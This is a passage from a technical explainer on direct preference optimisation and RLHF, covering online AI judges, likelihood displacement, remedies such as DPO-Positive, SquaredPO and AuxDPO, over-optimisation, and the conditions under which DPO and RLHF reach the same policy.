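| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 82% | 36% | 50% |
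| PaLM 2 Small | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 95% | 82% | 87% |

With the weakest judge, online DPO lost to offline DPO trained on human labels, so new answers alone were not enough. Human raters saw a smaller difference between the two, with average scores of 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with the reward model from their RLAIF baseline. This version beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with PaLM 2 Large as the direct judge.

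An AI judge's preferences are also easy to change. When Guo and colleagues instructed the judge to prefer helpful and very short answers, the policy's average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to 40. Human ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26, still slightly above the supervised model's 3.19.

Online DPO can in principle use human judges, but the number of samples it needs makes this difficult. Guo and colleagues saw a change in behaviour after about 2,000 steps, which required about 256,000 samples. The judge in online DPO is therefore usually an AI model or a reward model.

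AI feedback may train a policy better when the judge scores responses than when it only picks the preferred one. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used online AI scores to weight ordinary supervised training and reported better results than with online AI preferences. They also found that the scores agreed more closely with human judgements than the preferences did.

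### How recent models combine the methods

Developers now often use DPO as one stage among several. Ai2 trained Tülu 3 in 2024 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the reward comes from an outside check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests, so this stage needs no comparisons from people or an AI model. Ai2 used the same sequence for OLMo 2, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports consistent gains from the last stage.

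*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives scores after every training stage for a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter version. Olmo 3.1 is the same model after 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 750.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RL (Olmo 3) | After longer RL (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
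| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO improved chat and programming the most and slightly weakened instruction following. Reinforcement learning greatly improved instruction following and raised the mathematics score further. It also gradually removed DPO's gain in chat, so Olmo 3.1 ended with the same chat score as the supervised model. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, except its chat score rose slightly during reinforcement learning.

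DPO contributed more than these scores show, because it also prepared the model for reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can reinforce correct answers only if the policy sometimes writes them. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts. If DPO raised its success rate to 5%, that chance would be 34%.

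The Olmo 3 recipe is hard to classify as either RLHF or RLAIF. According to Blank and colleagues, the DPO data for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model consisted of 125,000 pairs labelled by delta learning, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. All of these were offline data, while the reinforcement learning that followed used new answers. Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code to general chat, where answers are harder to check.

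Other developers combine the methods differently. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert describes how Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a length-normalised form of DPO on partly online data before a final stage of RLVR. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 with DPO and a related loss in one offline stage, on answers scored by a reward model. SmolLM 3's developers used DPO after supervised fine-tuning but, as Ettinger and colleagues note, no reinforcement learning.

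Lambert suggests that DPO works best in recipes like Olmo's, which draw on answers from many models, and may do less in cleaner recipes. Lambert also thinks that DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most large labs have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. Lambert offers this as a hypothesis for why discussions of frontier models so rarely mention DPO.

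## What DPO training does to answer probabilities

DPO can lower its loss while making the preferred answer less likely, because the loss depends only on how that answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, β is 1, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer was preferred to the second. The table compares two policies that DPO could reach from the same reference policy.

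| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Answer nobody judged | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Preferred answer rises | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.288 | 0.10 |
| Preferred answer falls | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.288 | 0.43 |

Both trained policies make the preferred answer three times as probable as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. In the last row, though, the preferred answer has lost a quarter of its probability, and the answer nobody judged has risen from 0.2 to 0.6. That policy's implicit rewards predict that people would choose the unjudged answer over the preferred one 80% of the time, but nothing in the data supports this. In two-stage RLHF, the policy would shift this much probability to the unjudged answer only if the reward model gave that answer a much higher score.

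*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training reduces the loss. It calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

### Why the preferred answer can lose probability

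Each DPO update pushes the probability of the preferred answer y_w up and that of the rejected answer y_l down, but both pushes act on the same weights. Suppose a network had only one weight, and increasing it slightly raised log π(y_l|x) twice as much as log π(y_w|x). Training would have to decrease the weight to widen the gap between the two log-probabilities, and both would fall.

With many weights, let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. An update moves the weights in the direction g_w − g_l, so log π(y_w|x) changes in proportion to

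g_w · (g_w − g_l) = ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

This is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's is larger.

Razin and colleagues derive a score of the same form from the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes from the text so far and passes to its last layer. If H_w and H_l are the sums of these embeddings over the two answers, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

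CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. To test this, the researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score, took five groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and trained three models on each group separately. The groups with higher scores always showed larger falls, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers became more likely.

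CHES also depends on answer length. If every embedding were the same, the score would be positive whenever the rejected answer was longer than the preferred one. In practice, most embeddings point in similar directions, and the highest-scoring pairs often had longer rejected answers.

Displacement can occur even with one prompt and one-token answers. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to answer "No" instead of "Never" when asked whether it would say a given statement. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, almost all the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front. The reversal in meaning was therefore brief, but the exact token "No", which training was supposed to favour, had almost no probability left.

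Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, attribute the fall in the preferred answer's probability to pairs of answers that differ by only a few tokens. Suppose two solutions to a sum are identical except for one digit. The tokens before that digit have the same probabilities in both solutions and cancel out of the loss, but the tokens after it do not. If the next word has probability 0.95 after the right digit and 0.80 after the wrong one, training pushes the word's raw score up in proportion to 0.05 in the right solution and down in proportion to 0.20 in the wrong one. The network represents the two contexts almost identically, so the larger downward push lowers the word's score in both.

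Razin and colleagues found that edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement in ordinary chat data. Such data probably contain few nearly identical pairs, so this is weak evidence against Pal and colleagues' explanation of displacement in mathematics data or in answers that developers create by editing. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can also make the best answer less likely when the policy has too few adjustable parameters, even with unlimited data.

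### Training a model to refuse

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 370 training prompts, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose the preferred answer when both or neither were refusals. For over 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals.

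After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. In most pairs, both answers were refusals with similar embeddings, and training lowered the probability of one to favour the other. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred answers under DPO and three remedies.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
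|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO plus a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger gain than with the supervised term |
| DPO on refusals paired with non-refusals, from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

The filtering used a length-adjusted version of CHES. It produced the better refusal rates even though the preferred answers still lost a lot of probability. Much of that probability must have gone to other refusals, so the log-probability of the preferred answers is a poor guide to whether displacement has done harm.

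Filtering also discarded most of the data, keeping only 5%, or about 18 pairs. It still worked when they kept up to 15%, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. They had also chosen the highest learning rate at which training was stable, which was five times DPO's usual rate and may have made the damage worse. Displacement still occurred when they replaced DPO with IPO, and the preferred answers' log-probability fell by 73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama.

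### Supervised terms and DPO-Positive

A supervised term raises the probability of the preferred answer directly. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add one to the DPO loss for each pair:

L = L_DPO − α log π(y_w|x)/|y_w|

where |y_w| is the answer's length in tokens and α sets the strength of the term. In the three-answer example, with α = 1 and one-token answers, the loss is 0.80 if the preferred answer rises to 0.6 and 1.49 if it falls to 0.3. Both are below the starting loss of 1.61, so the term favours the first policy but does not rule out the second.

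Pang and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each problem in GSM8K and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The original model solved 55.6% of the test problems. DPO raised this to 61.8%, supervised training on the correct solutions to 65.2%, and DPO with the added term to 73.1%. DPO alone made the correct solutions less likely, while supervised training alone made both the correct and incorrect solutions more likely. Supervised training followed by DPO reached only 60.3%, so the two losses need to be used together.

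Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty only when the preferred answer falls below its reference probability:

L_DPOP = −E[log σ( β [ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − λ max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π(y_w|x))) ] )]

With λ = 5, the policy that lowers the preferred answer to 0.3 has a loss of 0.88, which is higher than with no training. The policy that raises it to 0.6 incurs no penalty, so its loss stays at 0.288. The penalty discourages a fall in the preferred answer's probability but does not rule one out, because a large enough fall in the rejected answer's probability can still outweigh it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the method prevents the preferred answer's probability from falling.

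### Other penalties

The DPO loss cannot enforce the KL penalty on answers outside the dataset. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the data. Each answer contributes π_ref(y|x) × t log t to the KL divergence, where t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). This contribution is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. A penalty over every answer also includes the answers whose probabilities rise when others fall. If the penalty covers only the dataset, the best policy gives each answer in the data at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward.

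Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those it wrote before this training. χPO, an earlier method, also changes the penalty.

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
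| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO clearly avoided DPO's decline, but a model that had learned nothing would score 50%, so the result is better evidence that SquaredPO avoids damage than that it learns preferences. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred answers still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO.

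Another option is to measure the KL penalty on answers the policy writes during training. Raheja and Pochhi describe a hybrid method, HyPO, that does this while applying DPO to stored comparisons. In the three-answer example, this penalty would favour the policy with a divergence of 0.10 over the one with 0.43. The drawback is that the policy has to generate text during training.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* instead weakens the gradient from rejected answers that are already unlikely. This is meant to counter the "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an unlikely answer concentrates probability on the most likely one. Suppose that partway through a rejected answer, four possible next tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the rejected answer uses the last one. A gradient step that lowers this token's log-probability also raises the other tokens' raw scores, by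 amounts proportional to their probabilities. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains ten percentage points, mostly from the middle two tokens, since the rejected token loses less than one.

### When a fall is expected

Some loss of probability is a normal result of moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues repeat an argument from *From r to Q* that applies when the reference policy has already learned to imitate the preferred answers. These answers then resemble samples from π_ref, so their average log-ratio is roughly

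E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −KL(π_ref‖π)

with y sampled from π_ref. This starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes.

The average log-probability of preferred answers can fall even at the exact RLHF optimum. In one example, answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, β = 0.5, and each pair is compared equally often. A is the preferred answer in 54% of comparisons, B in 33% and C in 13%. The optimal policy multiplies A's probability by 2.6 but cuts B's by about two thirds and C's by 95%, so the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls by 0.23. B counts as the preferred answer whenever it beats C, but a good policy should still produce A instead.

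In experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, summaries first improved and then got worse as the preferred answers lost probability. The researchers conclude that some loss of probability is necessary for improvement. Their results support this for their training setup, but it is not a general rule, because Pang and colleagues' best models improved while the preferred answers became more likely.

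The effect also depends on how many good answers a prompt has. A request for advice has many, so probability lost by one good answer may go to another. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that a mathematical problem has few correct responses and cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning.

The starting point also matters when researchers report a fall in probability. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the implicit reward of preferred answers under DPO rose early in training and then declined to about +2, while that of rejected answers fell to −25. An implicit reward of +2 means that the preferred answers were still more likely than under the reference policy, so the decline, which *ACPO* treats as displacement, was not displacement in Razin and colleagues' sense.

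### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In two-stage RLHF, a policy can exploit errors in the reward model, so that its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised a policy against the second model, and tracked the policy's gold score.

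DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows a similar pattern. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues varied β in training their Pythia models on 92,000 pairs of summaries, a formula from Gao and colleagues' work also described the win rates. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the curve is

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The curve rises to a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. It fitted the win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

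At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved further from the reference policy than the larger models and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation.

Developers cannot detect the problem from the training loss. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate. To know when to stop, developers need to judge newly written answers during training.

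Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the deterioration to the many policies that fit the comparisons equally well, some of which favour answers unlike any in the data. They illustrated this with a small network that chose routes through a tree. They first gave it supervised training on three routes, then trained it on a single comparison between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to routes absent from the training data. Repeated DPO runs also ended with different distributions, as one would expect if the loss does not determine a single policy.

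### Why answers get longer

An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so small changes add up in long answers. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the log-ratio rises by about 4 for an answer of 400 tokens and by about 2 for one of 200. When preferred answers are usually longer, a policy can widen the gap between the log-ratios of preferred and rejected answers without learning what makes an answer good. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier work by Park and colleagues, who found that DPO models kept writing longer answers after their win rates had stopped improving.

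Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how much the implicit reward depended on length by fitting a straight line to the log-ratios of new answers against their lengths. Length explained more of the variation in log-ratios for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and more when the policy was kept closer to the reference. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies more on simple features such as length. If so, a larger β may limit over-optimisation but increase the policy's relative dependence on length.

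They also tested Park and colleagues' remedy, which adds a length correction to the loss. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the remedy improved length-adjusted win rates but did not stop over-optimisation, and it did worse than ordinary DPO over part of the range of KL divergence.

Length normalisation, which SimPO also uses, divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. Making every token 1% more likely then raises the scores of long and short answers equally, so the gap between them does not change. RRHF, a 2023 method that Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, combined length normalisation with a supervised term on the best answer. But Chen and colleagues point out that a language model samples from its ordinary token probabilities, and that there is no clear way to sample from the length-normalised ones. A policy can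 therefore rarely write a good answer even when it gives that answer the highest average log-probability per token.

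## When DPO and two-stage RLHF give the same policy

DPO's loss comes from the two-stage RLHF objective, so the two methods should end with the same policy. They do if training finds the exact minimum of each loss and four conditions hold:

- The networks are flexible enough. The policy class, meaning every policy the network could become by changing its weights, contains the best policy, and the reward model can represent the corresponding scores.
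- The loss has a minimum at finite scores. It has none if, for example, one answer won all its comparisons.
- The comparisons link all the answers that the reference policy might write. Otherwise both losses have many minima, and the two methods can settle on different ones.
- There are enough comparisons. With too few, a policy and a reward model can generalise differently from the same data.

Azar and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4 that DPO and two-stage RLHF give the same policy even when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the loss has a minimum and the policy can be any distribution.

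For any reward r, let π_r be its best policy under the KL penalty. The implicit reward of π_r differs from r only by a function of the prompt, so the DPO loss of π_r equals the reward-model loss of r. If r has the lowest possible reward-model loss, then π_r has the lowest possible DPO loss, because the implicit reward of any policy with a lower DPO loss would have a lower reward-model loss than r.

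In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time, and the best-fitting scores are 0.576, 0 and −0.576. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, RLHF turns these scores into probabilities of 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. DPO reaches the same probabilities and so makes the same errors. A large triangle-curl harms both methods equally, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

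*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for networks of limited size. If the policy and the reward model can express exactly the same rewards, and there is no reference policy, DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same solutions regardless of how much data there is or what it covers. With a reference policy, the proof also requires the policy class to contain the best policy.

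*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) adds the further condition that the RLHF optimum must itself favour the preferred answer, which requires log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) to be greater than −1/β times the reward gap. The two methods can agree without this condition, which determines whether the RLHF optimum writes the better answer more often. With the skewed reference policy used earlier, the condition fails because the RLHF optimum writes B more often than A, although A has the higher reward. That policy still minimises the DPO loss if raters follow Bradley-Terry. If every pair instead has a fixed winner, no policy minimises the loss, whether or not the condition holds.

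### When the policy class is too small

Real networks cannot represent every distribution over answers. Gopalan and colleagues show what DPO does when no policy in the class has the true reward as its implicit reward, a case of what statisticians call misspecification. With unlimited data, DPO picks the implicit reward that minimises

Σ n(y,y′) × KL(true preference ‖ predicted preference)

where the sum runs over pairs of answers and n(y,y′) is the number of times people compared y with y′. They describe this as projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express. If the set contains the true reward, every term can be zero at once and the counts do not matter. Otherwise the policy has to fit some pairs badly, and the counts decide which ones.

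Their example has three answers with rewards 1, 2 and 0, a uniform reference policy, and a policy with a single adjustable number θ. The policy's probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can raise answer 1's probability only by lowering answer 2's. Suppose β = 2 and people compare only answers 1 and 3. The implicit reward gap between them is 2θ and the true gap is 1, so DPO sets θ to 0.5. This lowers the probability of answer 2, the best answer, from 0.333 to 0.186 and the expected reward from 1 to 0.879. The table compares this with other mixes of pairs.

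| Training | θ | Probability of answer 2 | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPO, only answers 1 and 3 compared | 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.879 | 0.722 |
| DPO, only 1 and 2 compared | −0.25 | 0.419 | 1.093 | 1.052 |
| DPO, only 2 and 3 compared | −1 | 0.665 | 1.421 | 0.888 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | −0.21 | 0.406 | 1.078 | 1.048 |
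| RLHF with the true reward | −0.33 | 0.448 | 1.127 | 1.055 |

Comparing only answers 2 and 3 gives the highest expected reward, but the policy moves so far from the reference that the objective ends below its starting value. RLHF with an accurate reward model can never lower the expected reward. The reference policy has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy with at least as high an objective value must also have at least as high an expected reward.

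The single-pair rows are not quite a fair comparison, because a reward model trained only on comparisons of answers 1 and 3 couldn't learn a score for answer 2 either. But DPO also fails when the other pairs are merely rare. If 98% of comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, and each of the other pairs makes up 1%, DPO ends with an expected reward of 0.886. A flexible reward model with enough data would learn all three scores from the same comparisons.

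The failure requires a lopsided dataset. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when comparisons between answers 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the data. Drawing both answers from the uniform reference policy would make all three pairs equally common, and DPO would then come close to the RLHF result. The example therefore gives more reason for caution with datasets assembled from other models' answers than with pairs sampled from the reference policy.

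### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ(y) to each answer's implicit reward in the loss. These numbers can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent, so fitting the data no longer requires distorting the policy. Developers discard the numbers after training.

Without a restriction, the extra numbers could fit the comparisons alone and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

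Σ_y π_ref(y|x) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) = 0

summed over prompts as well. When β is large, the RLHF optimum depends on a reward only through this kind of sum. The condition means that if δ were itself the reward, RLHF would leave the policy where it is.

In the three-answer example, the condition reduces to δ(1) = δ(2). The gap between answers 1 and 2 then depends only on θ, and matching the true gap of −1 gives 4θ = −1, or θ = −0.25. The difference between δ(1) and δ(3) absorbs the remaining error. AuxDPO reaches this result for any mix of pairs, as long as the comparisons link all three answers. The exact RLHF value is −0.33, and the two values get closer as β increases.

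Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They trained the model on either UltraFeedback or pairs made from other MMLU-Pro questions.

| Training | Accuracy after UltraFeedback | Accuracy after MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
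| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was especially large when only the last layers or a small set of added weights were trained, as one would expect if limited flexibility caused the problem. But the experiments did not include a two-stage RLHF model, so they do not show that AuxDPO comes closer to RLHF than DPO does.

The method they ran also differs from the theory. In the theory, possible answers far outnumber network weights, so many nonzero values of δ meet the requirement exactly. A real dataset has far fewer answers than the network has weights, so the only exact solution is usually δ = 0, which is ordinary DPO. Gopalan and colleagues avoid this by replacing the requirement with a penalty on each batch and keeping δ away from zero. The proof therefore does not explain the accuracy gains, though they may be real.

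### Which part is too weak

The argument so far assumes that RLHF's reward model is accurate. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, also consider reward models that cannot represent the true reward. They assume unlimited data and judge each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
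|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Both methods find it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class does not | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

A small change to the previous example illustrates the two cases with a clear winner. The rewards are now 1, 1 and 0, with β = 0.1 and all pairs compared equally often. If θ is the policy's only parameter, DPO leaves it at zero. Raters are evenly split between answers 1 and 2, and any change in θ would make the policy favour one of them. The comparisons with answer 3 pull θ in opposite directions and cancel. The objective therefore stays at 0.67. RLHF can favour one of the two good answers, so the policy it trains gives that answer almost every time and reaches 0.89.

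Suppose instead that the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model can only give scores of φ, −φ and 0. The reward model now fails as the DPO policy did. Its best φ is zero, so all answers score the same and RLHF leaves the policy at the reference. DPO finds the best policy, which divides its probability almost equally between the two good answers and reaches 0.96.

These examples are extreme because the weaker method learns nothing. In the example with a limited policy, the gap also disappears once β is above about a third, since RLHF then gives the uniform policy too. Gopalan and colleagues criticise an earlier version of this example as degenerate and symmetric, and their own example shows that DPO can also make a policy worse.

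When the policy and the reward model are both limited, the result depends on which rewards each can express. If they can express the same rewards, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO and RLHF learn the same reward and produce the same policy, with the same mistakes. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, RLHF with a reward model limited to scores of φ, −φ and 0 would lower the expected reward exactly as DPO does. A more expressive network does not guarantee a better result. Shi and colleagues construct cases in which DPO does better and cases in which RLHF does better, both when the policy can express more rewards than the reward model and when it can express fewer.

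Online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, helps in some of these cases. When both networks have the same limits, it can do better than both offline DPO and RLHF because it fits the reward on answers from the current policy. But Shi and colleagues give an example in which only the policy is limited and online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make it imitate RLHF.

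In practice, developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion. DPO fits the preferences with the larger model, but a policy also has more to represent. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while each token's log-ratio in the best policy also reflects how well the rest of the answer is likely to go. Shi and colleagues therefore expect a policy to run out of capacity sooner than a reward model of the same size.

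They tested the four cases with GPT-2-large and used another GPT-2 model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers and weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. The strong reward model was the true reward itself. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, but online DPO won when only the reward model was weak or when both were.

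These results fit the theory, but the setup made them likely. With the strong reward model, RLHF was given the true reward instead of having to learn it from comparisons. With the weak one, online DPO could still use preferences based on the true reward, while RLHF had to rely on a poor approximation of that reward.

When neither network was weak, RLHF gained an advantage as the researchers multiplied the true reward by larger factors. The theory also predicts this, because online DPO's updates only approximate RLHF's, and the error can grow with the size of the rewards.

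### How many comparisons each method needs

With limited data, DPO can do worse even when both networks could represent the right solution. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token answers. Each token has d numerical features, but only k of them affect the first token's part of the reward. With n comparisons, a reward model can reach an average squared error of about (k log d)/n in its score differences. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, whatever method a developer uses to fit the policy.

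The difference arises because a policy's choice of first token must account for the second. The best log-ratio for the first token includes the value of the continuations it makes possible. This value depends on the reference policy and can involve all d features even if the reward uses only a few. If an answer is a single choice and both models are linear in the same features, the policy and the reward model have the same parameters to learn, and the advantage disappears.

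The gain is probably modest. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that a good reward model may need only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, the number Liu and colleagues give for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, d is 1.6 to 2.9 times k log d. Ignoring constant factors, DPO would need 1.6 to 2.9 times as many comparisons as two-stage RLHF.

The result also depends on how developers fit the reward model. The bound of k log d/n applies to a method that limits the number of features directly, which can require searching a huge number of combinations. For a faster method, Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound of about √(k log d/n). Their lower bound for DPO holds once n is at least about d², and in that range the faster method's guarantee is weaker than the d/n error that DPO can achieve. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method.

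In their experiment with ordinary training, they trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of either overall quality or safety, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The reward model was still more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce, on both kinds of judgement. This supports the claim that DPO needs more data, but not the specific explanation for why, because implicit rewards that are sensitive to wording could produce the same pattern.

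### When the data miss some answers

A dataset has good coverage if it includes the answers that a trained policy might write. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) argues that DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF. Gopalan and colleagues describe the condition as requiring a number C such that no policy in the class makes any answer more than C times as probable as the reference policy does. A reference policy that gives every answer a probability of at least 1/C meets this condition. For a language model, C would be enormous, because almost every long answer has a tiny probability.

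RLHF needs less coverage from the comparison data because its KL penalty applies to answers the policy generates. Suppose the reward model's scores all lie within a range of R. The optimal policy can score at most R higher than the reference policy on average, so its KL divergence from the reference cannot exceed R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10. A policy that always wrote an answer with a reference probability of one in a million would have a divergence of 13.8, so it could not be optimal for RLHF. DPO could still produce that policy if the answer were missing from the comparison data, because its loss ignores such answers.

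Gopalan and colleagues question how much this argument explains. The argument shows that a policy can fit the data well and still be far from the reference, but not that DPO training would produce that policy. In their example, coverage is nearly ideal because the reference policy gives each of the three answers a probability of one third, yet DPO can still lower the expected reward. Good coverage is therefore not enough to prevent this when the policy class is too small.

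### Why reinforcement learning helps if it adds no information

Swamy and colleagues ask why methods that use a reward model to score the policy's new answers usually do better than DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons, so its scores cannot contain more of that information than the comparisons do. The new answers add none either, because the reward model scores them, rather than people.

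To study this, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, keeping the offline and online versions as similar as possible. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same comparisons. Both versions used the DPO loss, so differences between DPO and PPO could not affect the results. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair.

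When Swamy and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. Online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human judgements. Extra training steps did not explain the difference, because the versions compared took the same number of steps. They then considered several other explanations.

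Sampling new answers from the policy might help because feedback on answers it is likely to write could be more useful than feedback on other models' answers. Swamy and colleagues reply that, given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling. But nobody can do that calculation for a language model, so sampling could still help in practice.

*Offline methods stay less close to the reference policy.* Swamy and colleagues accept that this coverage argument explains part of the gap between online and offline methods, but not all of it. Adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on the policy's own answers, does not fully close the gap, and online methods also win on tasks where staying near the reference policy is not very useful. SimPO also performs well without such a penalty.

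Online training may be an easier optimisation problem, because extra examples can make a solution easier to find even if they contain no new information, much as extra numbers make a sudoku easier. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding more prompts and having the reward model label new pairs for them. This nearly tripled the online dataset but barely improved the win rate.

Even if reward models make better use of varied data, that cannot fully explain why online training can improve on offline DPO. The original comparisons came from many different models. Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs written only by the fine-tuned model and judged by GPT-4o, and online training still improved a policy that had finished offline DPO. When online training started from the fine-tuned model, however, it only matched offline DPO.

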